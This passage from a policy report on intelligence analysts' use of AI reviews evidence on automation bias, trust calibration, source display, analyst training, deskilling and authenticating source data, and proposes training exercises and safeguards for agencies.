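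The six participants mostly agreed that CISpaces would be useful and would improve their analysis. One wanted an "audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed", which the tool could provide. Another warned that drawing the diagrams would make the work take ten times as long, when analysts are already short of time. Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods may improve performance, but the participants only saw a demonstration and did not use the tool themselves. The study measured whether they intended to adopt CISpaces and does not show whether they would rely on it correctly.

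Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) ran a better test in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, using MAST, the scorecard based on the analytic standards. They built two versions of each of two systems, one designed to score well on MAST and the other to score badly. Two of MAST's creators co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in a good result.

The first system compared an identity photograph with a live picture and recommended "same person" or "different". A total of 146 US airport security officers used it, half with each version. Those with the high-scoring version, which showed the AI's confidence and further details, rated the system as more trustworthy on one of two trust questionnaires. They also took longer, at 13.3 seconds a decision against 11.3. They got 77 per cent of decisions right, against 75 per cent in the other group, but this difference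 could easily be due to chance. The algorithm alone would have scored about the same, since it was right on about 60 per cent of the 40 hard pairs and more than 95 per cent of the 40 easy ones.

The second experiment is closer to analysts' work. Twenty-three analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city. They used a system that grouped and summarised news reports, then wrote a 250-word report. The 11 who used the version with a high MAST rating, which included the original documents, found it more credible and less risky than the others found the low-rated version. Four researchers then marked the reports against the known answer, giving an average of 2.8 to those written with the high-rated version and 3.3 to the rest. With so few analysts, the difference does not show that the high-rated version made their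 work worse, but there is no sign that it made it better. Analysts can therefore place more trust in a system with a high MAST rating without doing visibly better work.

In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) examined 30 incidents in which US intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work, and found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the system had affected that trust. Seventeen arose before the person had used the system. In ten of the seventeen, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in the other seven on how other people had prepared its data. One participant distrusted a model because the analysts who labelled its training data could not answer "I don't know".

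In seven cases, trust changed while people were using the system. In four of these, another team confirmed or disputed its output. In two, participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the AI and no longer knew enough to recognise its errors. The remaining three cases arose after use, including when colleagues had acted on outputs that were verifiably wrong. These accounts come from memory and don't show whether the change in trust was justified, but they do show that giving each user a good training video won't determine how much a team trusts a tool.

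Analysts may also be less hostile to machines than talk of aversion suggests. The ten analysts with government and military experience in *SmartBook* (2023), a study of AI-written situation reports, said they did not hold AI to higher standards than human colleagues. But this was a design study, and they might behave differently after a few bad reports. A more recent experiment, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), tested whether 32 working analysts could tell real images from AI-made ones, which is a different skill from deciding when to accept a system's advice.

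### Experiments on military decisions

Larger experiments use people who are easier to recruit. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

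People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as overconfidence among beginners who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. This is hard to establish from the main measure, because it counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. People who switch more often may be more gullible or more willing to correct a mistake.

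Kahn and colleagues, who separated right advice from wrong, gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Of all the easier rounds counted, including those with right advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the researchers estimate that 8 per cent of the cadets' answers and 18 per cent of the comparison group's followed it. These figures are closer to the over-reliance rate in the worked example.

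The cadets and the public scored nearly the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agency that had surveyed only their trust would have missed most of the difference in their behaviour.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, or some 260 of the cadets' roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer, agreed with the AI and kept it, which is not aversion.

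The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later. The results may not apply to intelligence analysts, because the cadets are future officers and an aircraft's wing shape is much easier to check than a general's intentions.

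### Experts, doctors and language models

Expertise offers some protection against automation bias, but the amount depends on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. This is encouraging for analysts, who do care about the answer, but medical experiments, the closest large body of evidence on professionals, show that experts can still fail badly.

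*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Even among the very experienced, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Users would probably lose confidence sooner in a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures do not indicate everyday error rates.

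Other studies found milder effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Under time pressure, the rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7 per cent, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger. An analyst with a briefing due in an hour might likewise be misled by AI no more often than usual, but make larger errors when misled.

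Experiments with language models have also found over-reliance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to an advanced model showed significant automation bias when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. None of these participants were intelligence analysts, but the point about effort applies to any software. A design that lets analysts accept a summary with one click but makes them fill in a form to correct it encourages over-reliance.

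A trial in real clinics found less cause for concern. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment of the patient and found no systematic difference, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But similar notes don't show that the doctors caught its mistakes, and a few serious errors could go unnoticed among hundreds of ordinary consultations.

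Better models will not necessarily eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People stop looking for errors they rarely find. A better model may still reduce the total harm. If a model is wrong on 20 items in 100 and the analyst catches 80 per cent of the errors, four get through. If a better model is wrong on two and the analyst catches only 10 per cent, fewer than two get through. But the remaining errors may be the dangerous ones, since an opponent who plants a false message will choose one that the model gets wrong.

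### Sources, explanations and warnings

An agency can't make analysts check everything, but it can make checking easier, most obviously by showing the sources behind each output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on people who answered questions with a model's help. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw an explanation, links to sources or both. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the experiment. The last column applies them to a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

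| Shown with the answer | People correct when the model was wrong | People correct when the model was right | Expected score with a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | 58% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 78.2% | 66% |
| Sources only | 31.8% | 73.4% | 65% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% | 69% |

Explanations alone made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right, and a language model can write a fluent, persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Sources alone helped people most in resisting wrong answers, probably because people with sources spent more time on the task, especially when the model was wrong. Even with sources, people were right less than a third of the time when the model was wrong.

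The last column complicates the choice of display. With a model that is usually right, combining explanations and sources would produce the most correct answers, because wrong answers are rare and explanations help people accept the right ones. Sources alone are better if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with the date of an attack. Participants also preferred the combination, so an agency that asks its analysts which display they like may choose the one with which they catch fewer errors.

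Explanations have also had disappointing results in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, states that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation that takes ten minutes to check may therefore be worse than no explanation.

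The mere presence of sources can also mislead. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), users of a question-answering website reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Users who checked the citations reported less trust. A summary of the fuel intercepts with 20 references could reassure an analyst who opens none of them. Agencies should test whether the references support the text, link each one to the exact passage, and record how often analysts open them.

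Analysts seem to want to see the underlying material. All six in the CISpaces evaluation thought it very important to track where information came from, provided the record was unobtrusive until they needed it. One explained that a single report, repeated in different forms, can look like several independent ones. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) found that researchers who analyse interviews and similar material mostly judged a model by whether its results looked meaningful. Even those who knew the model's limits preferred looking at the data to reading its reasoning.

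Warnings are another option. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective, and that highlighting uncertain passages helped users catch errors in a recent laboratory study. Marking individual uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, also reduced over-reliance. But these stronger measures often slowed users down and did not reliably improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they may just replace some of analyst A's errors with unnecessary work.

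A simpler precaution is to ask for the analyst's own view before showing the model's answer. Salehi and colleagues built this step into both versions of their face-matching system because their earlier research found that it increased accuracy. An analyst could, for example, note the likely delivery date first. This would be pointless for 10,000 intercepts or a language the analyst can't read, but it would take only a minute for the few items that could change a judgement.

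### Error histories and feedback

An analyst who knows where a system fails can do better without getting better at judging individual outputs. Suppose 60 of the 100 fuel orders come from clear recordings, on which the model gets 57 dates right, and 40 come from noisy ones, on which it gets 23 right. An analyst who accepts the model's date for every clear recording and redoes every noisy one, still getting 70 per cent of those right, would end with 57 plus 28, or 85 correct dates, more than analyst A. Analysts who see only the overall figure of 80 per cent can't work out which outputs to redo, so an agency should publish error histories by task, language and type of source, next to the output they describe.

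The evidence that people use such information is mixed. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while comparable young people from the public made almost no distinction. Among all 9,000 adults, the description had much less effect on people with low general trust in AI than on those with high trust. A good test record may therefore fail to persuade the analysts who most need persuading. In both experiments the description was uninformative, because "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. It is sensible to rely on an accurate test record, but the cadets who responded to the label would have been misled just as easily by a false one.

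Test results go out of date, so analysts also need feedback on outcomes, which everyday work often doesn't provide. Analyst A accepted 14 wrong dates and, without a later check, will remember them as successes. An agency can correct this by spot-checking outputs that analysts accepted as well as those they rejected, and sending them the results. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Feedback on their own skill seems to have made the good performers more selective about advice, though they may also have had fewer mistakes to correct.

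On intelligence questions, the first feedback on an AI's output may be wrong. One of Dorton's participants recalled analysts elsewhere saying that an AI's output could not be accurate, but it later turned out to be right. If the agency had recorded the first verdict as the outcome, it would have taught its staff to distrust a correct system. Feedback should therefore begin with translations, locations and dates that someone can verify, and mark disputed cases as open. Analysts also need a way to report problems to the developers; another participant lost trust because there was no known way to do so.

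### Respected users and planted errors

Analysts listen to colleagues they respect, which makes those colleagues good leaders for a pilot. Dorton's ten cases on user involvement in development support bringing users in early, when they can still change the design. The National Academies committee thinks trust depends partly on reputation, including gossip. But none of this shows that pilots led by respected users improve how analysts rely on a tool. An admired analyst who likes a tool could as easily lead colleagues to trust it too much as to trust it the right amount. To reduce that risk, the agency could ask pilot leaders to publish the errors they found along with the time they saved, and include at least one well-known sceptic among them.

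An agency can test analysts' reliance on the system directly by planting errors, also called seeding errors. It inserts outputs it knows to be wrong, such as a summary with a changed date, and counts how many the analysts accept. An analyst who accepts 6 of 20 has an over-reliance rate of 30 per cent, though with so few items the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Combining results across a team would give a more precise estimate and be less threatening to individuals.

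The radiology experiment shows that planted errors can reveal automation bias, but it did not test whether planting errors reduces that bias. Planted errors might keep analysts alert, or they might teach them to look for obvious fakes and miss the subtle errors a real model makes. Too many would also make a good system look unreliable and make analysts reluctant to rely on it. If a model is wrong once in 100 outputs and the agency adds four planted errors to every 100, analysts will meet about five times as many errors as the model produces. The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, exclude those errors from the published error history and reveal each one straight after the analyst's decision. It must also stop any planted error, such as a false delivery date, from leaving the exercise and misleading the president's adviser.

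## Training users and keeping their own skills

An error history is useful only to analysts who know how to act on it. If it shows that a model often gets dates wrong in noisy recordings, the analyst still has to notice the noise, find the passage and replay it. ODNI's Directive 505 requires IC staff to understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with and holds them accountable for following it. An agency therefore has to teach that use. It also has to make sure analysts can still do enough of the work themselves to notice when the machine is wrong.

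### What a user must be able to do

Most analysts will never build a model, but they do have to write requests for one. An analyst who asks for "the signs that the army is about to attack" will probably get some, because the request assumes that they exist. It is better to ask for every fuel order in a set of 40 intercepts, with the unit, quantity, date and exact words, and to tell the model to write "not stated" where a detail is missing. The last instruction matters because models tend not to indicate when they lack an answer, a problem that Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised at a University of Virginia conference (NSDPI, *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, 2026).

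Users must also recognise typical errors. A model may drop a "not", merge two officers with the same surname, or treat one rumour as two reports because two people repeated it. Another speaker on the panel, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, warned that AI models are dominated by "recency bias". In the fuel example, a model could give yesterday's gossip more weight than a much better report from last month.

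To check a claim, the analyst has to read the cited passage and the lines around it, not just confirm that the intercept exists. A sergeant who says the fuel is coming on Tuesday may be repeating a story that he then calls nonsense.

Users need to know what they may enter into which system. Directive 505 requires AI to run on technology approved for the classification of the data it handles. A question can be secret even if it quotes no secret document. An analyst who types "Has the 4th Brigade moved its fuel?" into a public chatbot shows the company that runs it, and anyone who has hacked that company, which brigade the agency is watching.

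Finally, users must record what they did and report faults. A useful report includes the source text, the request, the model's output, the correct version and what would have happened if nobody had noticed the error. A comment such as "The summary was bad" doesn't give a developer enough information to find the fault. The directive requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on an AI system's performance, and a training course is the obvious place to do it.

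Other staff need different skills. A reviewer of a finished draft has to find the few sentences on which the judgement depends and ask to see their sources. A manager has to know how long checking takes. If checking one summary properly takes an hour, analysts who are asked for six in a morning can't properly check them all. Technical specialists must be able to measure error rates, explain them without jargon and work out what changed when a system gets worse. Directive 505 allows for these differences. It requires the IC's chief AI officer and its head of personnel to define basic and, where appropriate, advanced AI skills for different roles. Agency heads must then ensure that their staff have them. The directive doesn't set a number of training hours or require a test.

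### Ellison's "confident consumers"

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, George Ellison (2026) of the University of Lancashire proposes that every all-source analyst should learn enough about AI to commission and judge its outputs, but need not learn to build or operate the tools. Analysts can't leave this judgement to specialists, who may have an interest in making a tool look better or more mysterious than it is. Many specialists have also had such narrow technical training that they overlook whether a tool suits the question.

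Ellison wants analysts to be able to answer three sets of questions about a tool. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent score for an attack, based on fuel deliveries. The analyst would first ask what the tool was built to do, because one designed to forecast fuel shortages may be no use for forecasting a war. The analyst would then compare its training data with the present case, since deliveries to another country's army in peacetime might be a poor guide. Finally, the analyst would ask what the score represents. It may mean only that similar deliveries often came before large troop movements, including harmless exercises.

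Ellison thinks the amount of training should depend on the kind of output. Modest training is enough for "AI-facilitated" outputs, which analysts could have produced themselves given time, because they can redo a sample by hand and compare. Analysts need much more training to judge "AI-generated" outputs, which come from patterns that no analyst could have found alone, because there is no human version to compare them with.

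This distinction is useful for planning a course, but it can make ordinary summaries seem less troublesome than they are. A summary of 40 intercepts would count as AI-facilitated because an analyst could have written it, but its omissions are still hard to find. Training for summaries should therefore include practice in finding omissions, even though users need little explanation of the technology.

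An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that intelligence professionals must understand the proprietary algorithms they rely on, including their training data. This is unrealistic for commercial language models because suppliers publish little about what went into them. Ellison's question about training data is hard to answer for the same reason. The best substitute is the agency's own test on similar material, whose results analysts can learn to interpret in an afternoon.

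Ellison's paper argues for training but doesn't test a course. It relies on a Deloitte report from 2019, the National Academies' report from 2022 and a survey of public reporting from 2024, so it barely covers today's language models. Its basic recommendation, that everyone who uses these outputs should have the training, still seems right. That includes younger staff, whose familiarity with digital technology may make them less critical of it.

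### A course with a test at each stage

A course should test whether people can do the job, which is harder than testing whether they remember the slides. The Pentagon is moving towards such tests in hiring cybersecurity staff. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the official in charge wants to give candidates actual job tasks in a simulated network, with a strict time limit, and let them use AI. An analytic course could set similar tests using old intelligence questions. The table proposes one sequence, with lengths that are starting points for an agency to adjust as it sees who passes.

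| Stage | What the analyst does | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic course, two days | Practises requests, checks and fault reports on the agency's own tools | Sorts ten items by the system they may enter, with no mistakes, and checks a short summary |
| Past cases, three days | Answers questions from closed cases, using AI outputs with planted errors | Passes three exercises out of four |
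| Supervised use, one month | Uses the tool on current work while a mentor rechecks a sample | No serious missed error in 30 sampled outputs |
| Renewal, half a day | Practises on errors that testers found in the new version | Passes one new exercise |

The third test is less demanding than it looks. An analyst who misses a serious error in one output out of 20 would still have about a 21 per cent chance of getting through a sample of 30 without a miss. Spot checks should therefore continue after the month ends. Renewal should follow any change that requires testers to reapprove the system, because a new version may fix the errors that analysts have learned to look for and introduce new ones. A refresher on a fixed yearly date could come ten months after such a change.

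#### A sample exercise

The analyst gets eight translated intercepts, a six-sentence AI summary and 40 minutes to determine whether the 4th Brigade's fuel supply has changed this week. Three of the summary's sentences are wrong. One says that the brigade will collect diesel on Friday, but the quartermaster said it would not. Another gives a delivery date as the 21st instead of the 12th. The third cites two sources for a rumour, but both callers heard it from the same driver.

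The other three sentences are correct, though one includes a surprisingly large fuel figure, chosen to tempt suspicious analysts into rejecting it. The summary also omits a clerk's remark that the brigade has cancelled all leave. The analyst accepts or corrects each sentence, cites the intercept, adds anything important that is missing, and completes a record of use and a fault report.

| What the marker looks for | Points |
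|---|---|
| Each wrong sentence: 1 for spotting it, 1 for the right correction, 1 for citing the passage | 9 |
| Each correct sentence accepted | 3 |
| The cancelled leave found and added | 4 |
| A fault report that a developer could act on | 2 |
| A record of the request, the model version and the changes made | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** |

The pass mark is 15, but an analyst who doesn't catch the missing "not" fails regardless of their total score. Without that rule, someone could tell the president's adviser that the brigade is collecting fuel when it isn't, and still score 17. An analyst also fails by accepting everything, which earns 3 points for the correct sentences and perhaps 2 for the record, or by rejecting everything without reading the intercepts, which earns 3 for the errors and at most 4 for the paperwork.

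One exercise is too small a sample to judge an analyst. One who catches 70 per cent of such errors would catch all three only about a third of the time, so the course uses four cases. The cases also need different kinds of error, and at least one should have a summary without errors. Otherwise analysts will learn to expect three errors and stop looking after the third.

### What agencies teach now

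NGA, the imagery agency, has published the most detail about its training. In June 2024, DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* described the GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) course, which has separate versions for developers and users. The course follows an AI system from requirements to deployment. In the final exercise, students work as a team to deal with a model that has problems, over three rounds that each bring an unexpected development.

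The exercise sounds much closer to real work than a lecture would be. Anna Rubinstein, then NGA's head of responsible AI, said staff needed to understand where AI would succeed and fail "so we know where to look for problems". She also wanted the certificate to mean something. The course was then compulsory only in the data and digital innovation directorate, but NGA planned to open it eventually to anyone in the wider US imagery community who writes or uses such AI.

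Two years later, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate operations director, said that every new and existing employee must train in AI and data management, and that new recruits must also prove some ability in both, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). NGA has about 14,500 civilian, military and contract staff. The public accounts give no course hours, pass rates or number of people trained, and it is unclear whether GREAT is the course everyone now takes.

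Other American courses vary widely in length. FedScoop reports that the Marine Corps' basic AI course should take 45 minutes. *AI in National Security*, an online course from the Special Competitive Studies Project, takes about five hours and has enrolled 6,373 people. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes how teachers from the Army War College spent two days in February 2026 showing members of the Pennsylvania National Guard how to fit AI into their work. Virginia Tech's *Faculty members' AI expertise accelerates U.S. Navy preparedness* (2026) reports that 80 civilians at a Navy research centre in Dahlgren have completed three courses covering policy, the methods behind AI, and testing. None of these courses is specifically for intelligence analysts. Forty-five minutes is enough to explain what a language model is and which data to keep out of it, but leaves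 hardly any time to practise finding a false date.

Tools have also spread faster than training. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and others were on a waiting list. The same month, CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said that more than 1.6 million personnel had used the platform, so sign-ups came to about 3 per cent of users. Some of the rest may have learned elsewhere, and many probably use it for harmless office work, but the waiting list shows that people wanted more training than the Pentagon could supply.

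The White House tried to deal with this in Memorandum 11, ordering the director of national intelligence and the secretary of war to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" by 3 October 2026. The curriculum should teach relevant staff to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them up to date on what the best models can and can't do. No public version had appeared by early December.

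Some of the work appears to be at an early stage. Graham (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, that the Defense Department was creating "very basic" but compulsory AI training, citing Rebecca Morgan, who runs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. According to Graham, the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board is working on the requirements, so this may be part of the curriculum or a separate effort. Vincent reported in November that the Pentagon had also announced compulsory AI training for its cybersecurity workforce of about 240,000 people.

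Little is public about comparable schemes in allied countries. Dstl's guide offers British analysts and designers advice on working with AI, but it isn't a course. Almost all the published figures, including the American ones, show how many people enrolled or finished, not whether they became better at catching errors. The experiment that trained working analysts to recognise AI-made images is an exception, but it covered only a small part of the job.

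### Fear of losing the job

Staff who think a tool will replace them have little reason to learn it well or report honestly how much time it saves. According to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast 'safely' among top challenges*, Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, said at a conference in April 2026 that there was "a lot of fear" among employees that their jobs would disappear. NGA expects to spend three to five years changing its workforce and technology. Muth wants employees to be excited about the change, and the agency's next strategic plan will focus on professional development and new job skills.

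Her superior, Jay Harless, said some work would always be "purely human", such as final assessments and decision-making (DefenseScoop, *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources*, 2026). That may reassure a senior analyst, but someone who spends all day finding vehicles in photographs could reasonably take it as a warning. Nextgov/FCW reported that NGA was rebuilding after government job cuts the year before, which gives staff another reason to worry.

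Managers could tell each team which tasks they expect to automate, what its members will do with the time saved, and whether anyone's job depends on the result. General promises won't settle these questions. If managers plan to cut jobs, they should say so, because employees will find out anyway, and those who feel deceived are unlikely to spend their last months training a colleague or pointing out the AI's mistakes.

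### What people forget when a machine does the work

Muth's greatest fear was that in five years NGA would "lose a lot of expertise" because it had automated the tasks through which people learned their trade. She was speaking partly about human resources, but the same could happen to analysts.

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after doctors started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors carried out all 1,443 of these examinations without AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers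 didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than intelligence analysts. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for intelligence agencies because an analyst's work is almost entirely cognitive.

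Studies of generative AI have mostly tested people who were still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students learning mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested 52 mostly junior programmers. Those who learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools with AI help scored 50 per cent on a quiz, against 67 per cent for the rest, and weren't significantly faster. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

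None of the people in these studies were intelligence analysts, and each study leaves out something important about analysts' work. Finding a growth is more like searching a satellite photograph than deciding whether an agent is lying. The students and programmers learned for a few hours, while analysts take years to know a foreign army. Analysts may be worse off in one respect, though, because their judgement can weaken for years without a clear sign. A doctor can compare detection rates from one quarter to the next, and a pilot who gets lost in a simulator knows it at once.

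It doesn't matter if analysts lose some skills, such as sorting paper cables by hand. A skill is worth protecting if analysts need it to check the AI system's work, to do their jobs when the system is unavailable, or to make judgements the system doesn't make. They need to be able to read raw intercepts for all three reasons, but probably don't need to format endnotes for any of them.

#### Analysts who never learned the old way

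Recruits who use AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced analysts risk losing. Suppose a junior analyst used to read 40 intercepts a day, or about 9,200 in a working year. If a classifier now passes on only the five it ranks highest each day, the analyst will read about 1,150 a year, nearly all of them about something unusual. After two years, the analyst will have read many alarming intercepts and very few routine ones to compare them with.

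Dstl's guide draws on research into how firefighters and surgeons make decisions under pressure. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before and imagine how it might develop, which requires a stock of remembered cases. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, treats detecting patterns and forming hypotheses as central to analysts' work, and both depend on remembered cases too. Yet agencies are likely to automate beginners' work first. Defense One reported that the CIA's planned AI coworkers are meant to help with "basic tasks", and CyberScoop reported that NGA is reassessing what qualifications its entry-level jobs should require.

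AI could also help beginners learn faster. A recruit could work through 30 past crises in the time one real crisis takes to develop, and ask an AI tutor why an army moves its fuel before its tanks. Baker, who uses an AI agent at NGA, hopes it will eventually help to train him. The Turkish experiment gives some support for using AI tutors that withhold the answer, but it doesn't show that they can replace years of reading real traffic, including routine material.

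#### Three remedies compared

The most direct way for analysts to keep their skills is to work without AI at intervals. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. An analytic team could set aside one morning a fortnight, about 5 per cent of its working time. This would also prepare the team for system failures. But busy managers will cancel the sessions, and analysts may learn little if they never find out whether they were right. The agency should use closed cases with known answers, and choose the tasks that AI has taken over most completely.

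Asking analysts for a first judgement, with a reason, before showing them the AI's takes little time and lets them practise judgement every day on real questions. It gives them little practice in searching through raw material, because the AI has usually chosen the reports by then. Under pressure, analysts will also type a token answer such as "possible attack" and click through to the AI's judgement.

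Mentoring can teach what the other two can't, such as why a senior analyst distrusts one agent and believes another. It works best on a case that both have read in full, so that the mentor can ask what the junior noticed and point out what they missed. It takes time from the busiest people in the office. It also depends on having mentors who learned by doing the work themselves, and many of them will have retired in 15 years.

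There is no strong evidence that any of these remedies works for intelligence analysts, so an agency should choose among them by career stage and check the results. For their first six months, recruits could do their own triage and summaries with a mentor, and see the AI's version only afterwards. Experienced analysts could rely mainly on recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and on working without AI one morning a fortnight. Twice a year, everyone would be scored on a few new cases done without AI. If a team's scores fell, its manager would give it more unaided work while it still had people who remembered how to do it.

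## Authenticating the data that AI works on

An analyst who checks a summary against every intercept can still be misled if one of the intercepts is fake. A model summarises a forged call as fluently as a real one. The tests and exercises described so far would not catch the forgery, because they are designed on the assumption that the source material is correct. An agency therefore needs to authenticate the material separately, preferably before a model processes it.

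### Genuine, true and unaltered

Suppose an agent sends a two-minute recording in which a general seems to order the 4th Brigade across the border on the 12th. The team has to find out whether the general really spoke those words, whether what he said is true, and whether anyone has changed the file since it arrived. The answers can differ. A genuine recording could contain a false order, given to mislead eavesdroppers. A forger who knew the army's plans could fake a recording with the right date. Someone inside the agency's network could cut a "not" from a recording that was both genuine and true.

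To judge whether the recording is genuine, the team first asks how the agent got it, who else had it, and whether the general was where the recording places him. Forensic specialists then check the sound for joins and changes in the background noise, and compare the voice with known recordings of the general. They work from the original file if possible, because a messaging app may compress the copy and destroy the traces they look for.

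Forensics can't show whether the order was real. The team needs corroborating evidence that arrived by another route, such as satellite pictures of the brigade or a call between two of its officers.

Software can detect changes to a file after it arrives by calculating a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel or letter produces a completely different code, so if the current hash matches the one calculated on arrival, the file has not changed. The agency should store the hashes separately, because an intruder who could replace both a file and its hash would go undetected. A digital signature also links the file to an identity. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign that exact file. Access logs show who opened or copied the file.

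NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Britain and New Zealand, recommends hashes and signatures for the data that AI systems use. It also recommends an append-only ledger, a record that staff can add to but not delete from. If someone crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry and the original stays.

Hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before the source published the data, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre and agencies from seven other countries issued in March. For the general's recording, a match would show only that the agency still has the file the agent sent.

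### What a signed record proves

Content Credentials are signed provenance records that accompany an image, video or audio file. A record can state which camera or program made the file and when, what edits followed, and whether generative AI was used. The signature ties the record to the file, so software can detect a later change to either. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the technical standard.

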